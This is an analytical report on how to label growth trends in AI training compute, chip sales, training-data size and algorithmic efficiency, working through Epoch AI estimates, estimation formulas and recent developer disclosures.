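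The training compute of language models grew much faster when the models were still small. In its 2024 report on training compute, Epoch AI found that the compute used for notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024. Measured in OOMs a year, that is more than twice as fast as chip sales now grow, at about 2.5× a year. Growth for the ten largest language models slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, by which time they had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, used 1.1 × 10^23 operations in 2019, and GPT-3 used nearly three times as many seven months later. A frontier series that starts in 2017 would show a slowdown because it includes this catching-up, which a series that starts in 2020 leaves out.

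Single models can also decide the label. Epoch AI found that growth among the ten largest AI models of all kinds slowed around 2018, to 4.2× a year. If the two Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero count, the later rate is 3.3×. Relative to the 6.9× that Epoch AI gives for 2010 to mid-2020, the rate ratio is 0.74 without them and 0.62 with them, so one choice gives "continued" and the other "slowed". (The two periods overlap, so both ratios are probably a bit too high.)

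In the same report, Epoch AI concluded that the trend for notable models had held since its previous study in February 2022. Compute grew 4.4× per year both before and after that date, but the 90% interval for the later period was 1.5× to 11.8×. On a log scale, that interval is consistent with recent growth at about a quarter of the earlier rate or at 1.7 times it, so the recent trend is undetermined under the interval rule.

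### How outsiders estimate training compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, the calculation is short:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure on Epoch AI's list.

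If a model's size is secret but its training hardware is known, one can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 of them take 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Training compute can also be estimated from training cost instead of hardware details. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, and we assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour and again runs at 40% of its top speed, the money buys about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI lists the model at 2.7 × 10^25.

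For a model with no such clues, Epoch AI estimates training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to do as well. This method overestimates the compute if the company has found a way to train equally good models with less.

Epoch AI assumes that its estimates are unbiased, meaning that errors in both directions cancel out. Random errors would mostly widen the interval around the growth rate. A constant bias would matter little, because doubling every estimate leaves the growth rate unchanged. But a bias that grows over time would distort the growth rate. If the estimates were right at the start of 2023 but three times too high by mid-2025, the true growth rate for the recent half would be about 3.5× a year instead of 5.6×, and the rate ratio would be 0.82 instead of 1.13.

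### Kaplan's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) adds that quite a few used far fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

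Vladimir Nesov's reply in that thread shows how an estimate can end up four times too high. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) and 120 training tokens for each. The formula gives

6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure, Nesov revised these to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither change is drastic, but if tokens rise in proportion to parameters, compute rises with the square of the model's size. A moderate error in size therefore becomes a large error in compute.

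At least one public estimate agrees with what the developer has said. In early 2025, according to 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів*, Anthropic told Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP is consistent with that. Kaplan's remark therefore doesn't show that the whole series is inflated, and the concern is mainly about the most recent estimates.

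The last of the series' 42 frontier models came out in July 2025, and Grok 4 is still the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The fitted line would have reached about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by April 2026 and 1.5 × 10^27 by November, so a Claude model below 10^26 is at least six times under the line in spring and fifteen times under it in autumn. This gap may not mean a sharp slowdown, because the statement covers only "most" Claude models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26, which is about half the line's April value and within the normal scatter.

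Most of these Claude models may not belong in the frontier series. After Grok 4, the fifth-largest language model on the list stood at 5 × 10^25. Two new models of 10^26 would take fourth and fifth place, and the rule would then exclude everything smaller. The series could therefore keep rising because of other companies' larger runs while some of the most capable models dropped out of it. Until recently, "frontier" could mean both the most compute and the most capability. By Kaplan's figures, the two no longer go together, so a report that uses this series should state which it means.

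It takes very few models to change the result. If only two models had entered the top five in the first half of 2026, one in February and one in May, each at 10^26, the recent growth rate would be 3.4× a year instead of 5.6×, and the rate ratio would be 0.81, with an interval of 0.50 to 1.26. The label would still be undetermined, but the data would rule out an acceleration, whereas the actual data rule out a slowdown.

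When Epoch AI updated its page in November 2026, it still gave growth of 5× a year since 2020. That figure is well supported as an average over the period, but it can't establish that growth continued in 2026. That year should therefore stay unlabelled until OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publish figures like Kaplan's or Epoch AI revises its estimates.

### Chips sold

The chip series measures what the whole industry buys. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that companies mostly don't disclose how many chips they sell, so these figures are estimates too. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by prices and uses the company's comments on its earnings to split sales between chip types. Where a company's financial quarters don't match the calendar, Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales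 within each financial quarter, which smooths out sudden changes.

Growth fell from roughly 6× a year in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024, which gives the earlier rate ratio of 0.51 and counts as slowed. Growth since 2024 is also exponential by the shape test, because two and a half years at a steady 2.5× a year multiply both quarterly sales and the yearly gain by 9.9. Over the whole period from 2023, the growth rate roughly halves, so the shape is subexponential.

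Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which underlie an earlier version of the series, can be used to check this and to track power and cost. The table's totals include only Nvidia and Google chips.

| Chips sold in the quarter | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | Third quarter of 2024 | Growth in 2023 | Yearly rate afterwards | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 91,000 | 534,000 | 1,015,000 | 5.9× | 2.4× | 0.48 |
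| Rated power (megawatts) | 109 | 414 | 846 | 3.8× | 2.6× | 0.71 |
| Cost (billions of dollars) | 2.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 | 4.5× | 2.5× | 0.62 |

(Google's figure for the end of 2022 covers only two months of the quarter. Filling in the third would lower the 5.9× to about 5.5×.)

The slowdown in computing power looks solid even without a published interval. Given growth of 2.5× since 2024, the label would be "continued" only if sales had grown by less than 4× in 2023. Growth in 2023 would be just under that threshold, at 3.8×, if every estimate for the end of 2022 were at the top of its 90% range and every estimate for the end of 2023 were at the bottom, but such a consistent run of large errors is very unlikely.

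The baseline matters far more. In 2022 the computing power of Nvidia's chips rose by only 8% between the second quarter and the fourth, because the A100 was near the end of its run and the H100 had barely started shipping. Relative to those months, growth of 2.5× a year is a large acceleration. Epoch AI describes 2023 as a surge that followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100. Claims that chip sales have slowed use 2023, the most unusual year on record, as their baseline.

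Coverage also affects the measured growth rate. Epoch AI's quarterly list has entries for AMD, Huawei and Amazon only from the start of 2024. Adding up every entry gives growth of 7.9× between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, compared with 5.9× for Nvidia and Google alone, and most of the difference comes from the added companies.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Google's chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Quarterly growth varies too much to label the trend from a single quarter.

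### Performance per dollar

The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips grew to a majority of new spending.

Average compute per dollar improves in spurts because the gains come more from new chip generations than from price changes on existing chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 provides 3.2 times as much compute as an A100 and costs 2.1 times as much, so it provides about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar. The average rises as buyers switch to the newer chip. The H100's share of spending on Nvidia's AI chips rose from 32% at the end of 2022 to 92% a year later, so further switching could add little until Blackwell arrived.

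The label depends on the period chosen, since data from 2023 to mid-2024 would have suggested stagnation and data from mid-2024 onward would have suggested rapid progress. The first period can't serve as a baseline for the second because its rate is close to zero. A fair comparison needs windows that each cover a whole chip generation and start and end at the same point in the cycle, such as the quarter in which the new chip first accounts for half of all spending. Since 2023, only one full chip switch has followed the switch to the H100, so the series' change in pace can't be labelled yet.

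### Training cost, power and data centres

Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year, or 0.54 OOMs. This is close to the 3.4× a year expected from the other two series, in which compute grows 5× a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year. The agreement supports the arithmetic but adds no independent evidence, and an error in the compute estimates probably carries over into the cost estimates.

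Too few training costs have been disclosed to establish a trend. GPT-4 cost about $100 million in 2023, and if costs grew 3.5× a year, a leading run in mid-2026 would cost nearly $6 billion. A run of 10^26 operations, at the same assumed $2 an hour, costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. The final training run of most Claude models therefore costs a percent or two of one quarter's spending. Experiments and serving customers presumably account for much of the rest, so a company's compute budget can grow quickly while the size of its training runs does not.

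Power use grows more slowly than computing power when chips become more efficient. The rated power of the chips in the table above has a rate ratio of 0.71, just inside the band for "continued", although computing power from the same purchases clearly slowed. The power series has too few quarters and no interval, so its label is undetermined. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a longer record for individual sites, covering more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It reports that the power needs and hardware costs of the leading systems each doubled roughly every year. It also describes systems that drew as much power as a medium-sized city by 2025.

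The available figures give levels of total power but no usable growth rate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives more than 10 gigawatts for all the chips sold by January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives tens of gigawatts by July. The first figure covers only hardware and the second may cover more, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable growth rate.

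According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3× a year. The record went from 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents within a month, then to 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. By November 2026 it was 1.5 million. The series starts in 2024, so there is no earlier period to compare this growth with.

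Spending by the large cloud companies has risen much less steeply. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, their capital expenditure quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026, or about 1.6× a year. This roughly matches the chip series. If computing power sold grows 2.5× a year and the amount each dollar buys grows 1.49× a year, spending on chips has to grow 1.7× a year.

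### How far ahead a label can reach

Epoch AI expects the trends in compute to continue through 2030. Whether the label "continued" fits a scenario for those years depends on which compute series the scenario uses.

Training compute has been growing faster than the hardware used for it. Epoch AI's analysis of training durations found that the computing power used for frontier runs grew about 2.4× a year, nearly the same as the world's stock of Nvidia computing power. For training compute to grow 5× a year, the remaining factor of 2.1 has to come mostly from longer runs or fuller use of the chips. A 100-day run that doubled in length every year would take 1,600 days after four years, longer than any company would wait for a model. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing replaced that factor, training compute would grow 2.4× a year. The rate ratio would then be 0.54, and the label would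 change to "slowed" even with no shortage of chips or money.

Companies could respond by giving each run a larger share of their hardware. They could also take more of the world's AI compute, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025. But if their compute grew 5× a year while chip sales grew 2.5×, a 25% share would reach 50% in one year and 100% in two. After that, as Epoch AI notes, their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips. Kaplan's figures suggest that this limit is further away for a single run than for a company's total, because most Claude runs use so little of Anthropic's compute. Whether the frontier series keeps growing at 5× may then depend on how the companies choose to use their chips.

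Money is the constraint on chip sales. Spending growth of 1.7× a year for four years is an eightfold increase, and AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of the year. They can borrow or raise money from investors, but an eightfold increase would need either much higher revenue or lenders willing to wait a long time for repayment.

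Construction plans offer firmer evidence, though only for a couple of years. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so many of the sites that will open by late 2028 must already be under way. The largest that Epoch AI expects is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Growth from 1.5 million in November 2026 to that size would be about 2.2× a year, well below the recent 3.3×. Another company may still announce or expand a larger site, so 2.2× is a minimum. Such plans can justify a scenario's label for data-centre capacity up to about 2028, but a label for 2030 is an assumption about investment and should be described that way.

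## Labelling the training-data series

Although training compute depends on how many tokens a model processes, the growth of datasets is harder to label than the growth of compute because developers can count the same data in several ways.

### What the counts include

Epoch AI counts each piece of training data once, even if it is used several times in training. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes the series, compares this to teaching someone to identify birds from 100 photos. The dataset size is 100 even if the student goes through the photos several times. A model trained with three passes through 10 trillion tokens has a dataset size of 10 trillion, but its training compute depends on the full 30 trillion tokens processed.

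Developers also collect more text than they use, and a headline could give either amount. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers started with 20 trillion tokens and selected a training mixture of 10 trillion.

Token length varies too. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, but the model's tokenizer can merge several words into one token. Other recent tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. That 20% gap equals about two months of growth at 2.6× a year, so it matters when comparing two models but hardly affects a ten-year trend.

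### The historical rate

Hobbs and colleagues give the 2.6× figure for the growth of frontier models' training data since 2010, citing Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a revision of a 2022 paper, examines how long the supply of human text could last. It estimates growth of 2.4× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 3.0×, from about 80 language models released since 2010. Epoch AI's page on dataset sizes, which includes models up to August 2025, gives 3.7× for language models.

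Growth of 3.7× a year is 1.5 times as fast as growth of 2.4× a year when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Someone who used the lower rate as the baseline and the higher one as the recent rate would come close to reporting an acceleration, even though both rates cover largely the same years.

The choice of models probably explains part of the gap. Until 2020, Epoch AI's list includes many academic models trained on the same tiny dataset of 930,000 words. Such models then disappear from the list, which makes a line through all the points steeper.

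The size of the largest dataset on the list, by contrast, grew 6.3× a year from 2010 to September 2016, when Google's translation system GNMT used 390 billion datapoints, and 1.7× a year from then until Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025. The growth rate fell by 71%, so the growth is subexponential. But if we split the series at GPT-3's release in May 2020 instead, the rates are 3.1× and 2.5×, which are close enough to count as exponential.

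The yearly gain in the historical series rose from millions of tokens to trillions, so growth was not linear. "Exponential" fairly describes the average growth, but it is unclear whether growth was exactly exponential.

### Do recent models fit the older rate?

A narrower selection gives a better baseline. Epoch AI's list has 31 text-only language models from 2020 to 2023 that took at least 10^23 operations to train, a threshold that excludes small academic models. Training dataset size across these models grew 2.3× a year (95% interval 1.8× to 3.1×).

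The same rule selects 26 models from February 2024 to August 2025, with growth of 2.7× a year. The rate ratio is 1.17, with an interval of 0.56 to 2.0. One suspicious entry strongly affects this result. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. Dividing the larger model's listed compute by six times its 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion, so the entry looks as if it was inferred from compute rather than counted from text. Without it, growth is 2.1× a year and the rate ratio is 0.88, with an interval of 0.38 to 1.6. Both intervals include 1, so the change in pace is undetermined with or without the entry.

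The next table compares disclosed counts, in trillions of tokens, with what growth of 2.6× a year from Llama 3 would have produced.

| Model | Date | Tokens | At 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 40 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 49 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 | 100 |
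| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | 10.6 | 110 |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | 10 | 130 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 140 |

The Kimi K2 figure comes from *Kimi K2* (2025), the DeepSeek figure from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the Mellum figure from *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026).

The largest datasets of April 2025 nearly kept up with the older growth rate, but none of the 2026 models comes close. Starting from Llama 3 makes that rate harder to match, because it had the largest dataset on the list at the time. But even from the 7 trillion or so tokens that a typical model used then, growth of 2.6× a year would have reached 49 trillion by April 2026, well above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion.

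DeepSeek's models allow the cleanest comparison between two dates, because V4 uses nearly the same tokenizer as V3. Their training data grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, from about 15 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024 to 33 trillion for V4-Pro, which NVIDIA (2026) dates to 23 April 2026.

Adding the four 2026 models to the fit, still without gpt-oss-120b, lowers growth since 2024 to 1.5× a year. The rate ratio falls to 0.46, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.87, which would rule out an acceleration but not quite establish a slowdown. The data don't support even that conclusion, because the four were included only for having published counts, and Mellum 2, with 12 billion parameters, was never meant to compete with the largest models.

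### How much human text is there?

Dataset growth attracts attention mainly because the supply of human writing is limited. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They started from the size of the indexed web, the part that search engines cover:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

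The estimate uses central values of 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, which give about 440 trillion tokens. Simulating the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that range comes from the number of pages, which was inferred from the size of Google's index and could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

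Experiments with filtering suggest that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. Models can also learn more from a text by training on it several times, which multiplies the effective size of the stock by perhaps three to five. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its effective size, the adjusted stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion.

The 300 trillion tokens therefore correspond to roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens, each read about three times. A series that counts each token once, as Epoch AI's does, should be compared with 100 trillion. The 300 trillion figure is the right limit for tokens seen in training, including repeats.

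As a check, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much internet users write. They got 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach. They treat this as an upper bound because much of that text is private and scattered across competing platforms.

The estimate has already changed a lot. The 2022 version put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and projected that models would use it up by 2024. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on more than that. By then researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. They had also found that repeating data did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. Epoch AI's scaling publications from late April to November 2026 don't include another revision. But the 2024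 revision came from better ways of using text rather than from finding more of it, and a future revision could too.

### When would datasets reach the limit?

Villalobos and colleagues project that models will use the full stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with 2028 as the median. They average two forecasts of dataset size. One continues the historical trend, and the other derives the dataset from training compute. The most efficient use of a given amount of compute is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Combining this ratio with the earlier formula for training compute, C, gives the number of tokens, D:

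D = √(20C/6)

If compute grows 5× a year, the best dataset size grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2×, a year, which is close to the historical rate. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens.

Developers often use more data than this formula suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter, the date would move from 2028 to 2027. With 100 times as many, the date would have been 2025.

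The simpler calculation at a constant 2.6× a year needs only the starting dataset D and the stock S:

years left = log(S/D) / log(2.6)

| Starting dataset | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 15 trillion, April 2024 | 2.0 years (2026) | 3.1 years (2027) | 4.4 years (2028) |
| Qwen3: 36 trillion, April 2025 | 1.1 years (2026) | 2.2 years (2027) | 3.5 years (2028) |
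| DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 33 trillion, April 2026 | 1.2 years (2027) | 2.3 years (2028) | 3.6 years (2029) |

A stock ten times larger would take only 2.4 years longer to reach. The growth rate matters at least as much. At 1.5× a year instead of 2.6×, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in late 2031 instead of 2028. New writing adds at most about 10% a year to the stock, which would delay the 2028 date by three months.

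Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress at once. Developers could keep the dataset fixed and train larger models on it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be equivalent to up to two more OOMs of compute, or nearly three years of growth at 0.7 OOMs a year. Better data selection would also help, but its benefits count as algorithmic efficiency.

### Why the series is breaking down

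The companies with the strongest models have mostly stopped publishing dataset sizes. Epoch AI's list has no Claude or Gemini models, and its only OpenAI models after GPT-4 are the two open ones. Even the GPT-4 entry, 4.9 trillion tokens, is an estimate. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion from compute, a difference as large as a year's growth at 2.6×. Nesov's revised guesses for the Opus 4 models imply an even bigger change, from 78 trillion tokens to 27 trillion.

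Most developers of open models still publish the size of their training dataset but say little about what is in it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 27 releases whose weights are public but whose training data and code mostly aren't. They found that 23 disclosed the size of the dataset, five disclosed how the developer had acquired the data, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject. They also made 24 comparisons between successive releases, including those of more open developers, and found that disclosure got worse in 11 and better in six.

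That breakdown matters more as developers train on text written by AI. The datasets in *K2-Horizon* (2026) total 21.6 terabytes, a quarter of which is web and question-answering text. Much of the rest is worked solutions, rewritten text and generated tasks. If a model rewrites one web page ten times, the dataset gains ten pages of unique tokens but very little new information. AI can also produce a practically unlimited amount of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than any dataset in the table of disclosed counts. A series that includes such text can pass 300 trillion tokens without using up the stock of human-written text.

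Images cause a different problem, because the number of tokens in a picture depends on the model's design. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing visual tokens with text from early in training, so one total covers both. According to arxiviq's *Kimi K3*, the later Kimi K3 model merges neighbouring parts of each image, which cuts the number of visual tokens for the same pictures to a quarter.

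Reinforcement learning fits the series worst, because the developer supplies tasks and a way to score the answers, and the model writes the text it learns from. DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V4 this way, and Kimi K2 learned in real and simulated environments. Suppose a model attempts a 200-token task 1,000 times, writing 20,000 tokens each time. The task adds 200 tokens to the dataset if we count what the developer supplied, and 20 million if we count what the model wrote. Neither count measures how much the model learned, which also depends on how hard the task was and how reliable the scoring was.

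The training-data series is therefore labelled "undetermined" from 2024 to August 2025 and has no label after that. The published 2026 counts are weak evidence of a slowdown, because they come from a few open models and may leave out most of the growth in synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A scenario can still label the trend in human-written text alone if developers report the amount of that text separately, preferably in bytes instead of tokens.

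## Labelling algorithmic efficiency

Gains from better data selection count as algorithmic efficiency, which in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes data quality and training techniques as well as algorithms.

Measuring efficiency gains directly requires training a model with older methods at today's scale and comparing its compute with a current model's, and hardly anyone pays for that. Researchers instead infer the gains by fitting a formula to models that developers built for other purposes, so any label depends on the formula as well as the data.

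### Where the eight-month halving time comes from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) contains the widely quoted estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Performance here means loss, the measure of prediction error behind perplexity, on Wikipedia articles and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The data cover 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

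The calculation starts from a scaling law, a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. (Ho and colleagues set E to zero in their preferred version because their data don't pin it down.) They then replace N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication date Y:

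N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Under the plain scaling law, an old and a new model with the same N and D should have the same loss. If the newer models do better, the fitted rates of algorithmic progress, a and b, account for the difference. Because training compute is about 6ND, the two rates add, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. With hypothetical rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the halving time would be 0.69 years, or 8.3 months.

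The real fit gives a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. A doubling time of 1.5 months would be a gain of 256× a year.

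The estimate excludes post-training, cannot separate better algorithms from better data, and stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not observe a gain that large in their data, and they do not claim that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

### Is the exponential in the data or in the formula?

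Efficiency grows exponentially in this formula whatever values a and b take. If progress had come in three sudden jumps, the fit would still have produced a halving time. The constant rate is therefore an assumption that has to be checked against other evidence.

Ho and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant rate by letting the rate change once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 separately. The halving time was shorter after each date, though the difference was large only for 2017. That counts against linear growth, under which a tenfold gain in efficiency would make the next halving take ten times as long. But Ho and colleagues describe the test as underpowered, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

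They also fitted formulas in which α and β change over time. An innovation then saves a different share of compute at different scales, so there is no single halving time. These versions explained 88% to 91% of the variation in the held-out models, compared with about 91% for the preferred version, so there is little evidence for choosing one over the other.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular algorithmic innovations to measure how much compute each one saved. Most reduced compute by less than half. Together, the tested innovations reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their individual savings would have given a factor of 21.7.

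The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The advantage kept growing with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute that developers were using in 2023 and added estimates from other research:

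| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Other innovations counted | 2.6× | No |
| Total | 3,360× | |

The total gain is 2.1× a year, and two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the whole period might have been 20×, or about 1.3× a year.

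This leaves part of the earlier estimate unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues find a 6.5× gap between their 3,360× and the 22,000× above, but their figure starts in 2012 and the larger one starts in 2014. At one halving every 8.4 months, eleven years would give about 54,000×, so the gap over equal periods is about 16×. Better data and tokenizers may explain some of it.

A gain that depends on scale can also look like continuing progress when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose a developer adopts a modern Transformer and never changes it, but uses 4.1 times as much compute each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM and 0% relative to an ordinary Transformer.

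Their figures imply that the advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If training compute grew only 2.4× a year, as it might once training runs stop getting longer, the same algorithm would appear to improve by 35% a year instead of 63%. Slower growth in compute could therefore also appear as slower algorithmic progress.

The experiments were small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Tuning LSTMs for large scale might also have narrowed the gap. Somewhat reassuringly, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues make the difference between the scaling exponents 25% larger or smaller.

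Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this problem has little effect on the figures AI companies use internally. Davidson guesses that they compare each new method with one from a few months earlier. In the example of the unchanged Transformer, such comparisons would show one large gain at the switch and nothing afterwards. The guess is reasonable, but no one can check it unless the companies publish those comparisons, as Davidson asks.

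### Later estimates

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated efficiency from prices. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then calculated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 4.6-fold a year. Competition keeps the markup on such models low, so most of the fall should reflect technology. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves 3.2×, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. (Epoch AI's current figure for chips, 1.49× a year, would give 3.1×.)

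That is the efficiency of running models, which need not improve at the same rate as the efficiency of training them. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. With those models included, the hardware-adjusted gain is 0.85× a year (interval 0.42× to 1.7×), meaning that a given score became slightly more expensive. Removing models that were no improvement tends to produce a falling price, though buyers have good reason to ignore such models.

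The estimate of about 6× in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a capability score C that combines 38 benchmarks. It relates the score to training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from compute alone, and b the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the same family, where the training method stays the same. They also measured how fast b rose among the leading models. With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9×.

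The weak point is k, which is estimated from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Used on their own, the first two families give gains of 5× and 4× a year respectively, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. The researchers were suspicious of the 20× result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1× to 50×. When they used the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×.

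Epoch AI, whose researchers led that work, published a much lower figure in the same month. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that new training techniques and better data reduce the cost of developing a model by 3× a year. Epoch AI's trends page, updated in November 2026, lists rates for capability, compute and chips but none for algorithmic efficiency.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that uses METR's time horizons. The estimate is equivalent to a yearly gain of 3.6×, with a 95% interval of 2.0× to 37×.

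| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Data | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction loss | 231 language models | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments | Prediction loss | Small training runs, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Not given |
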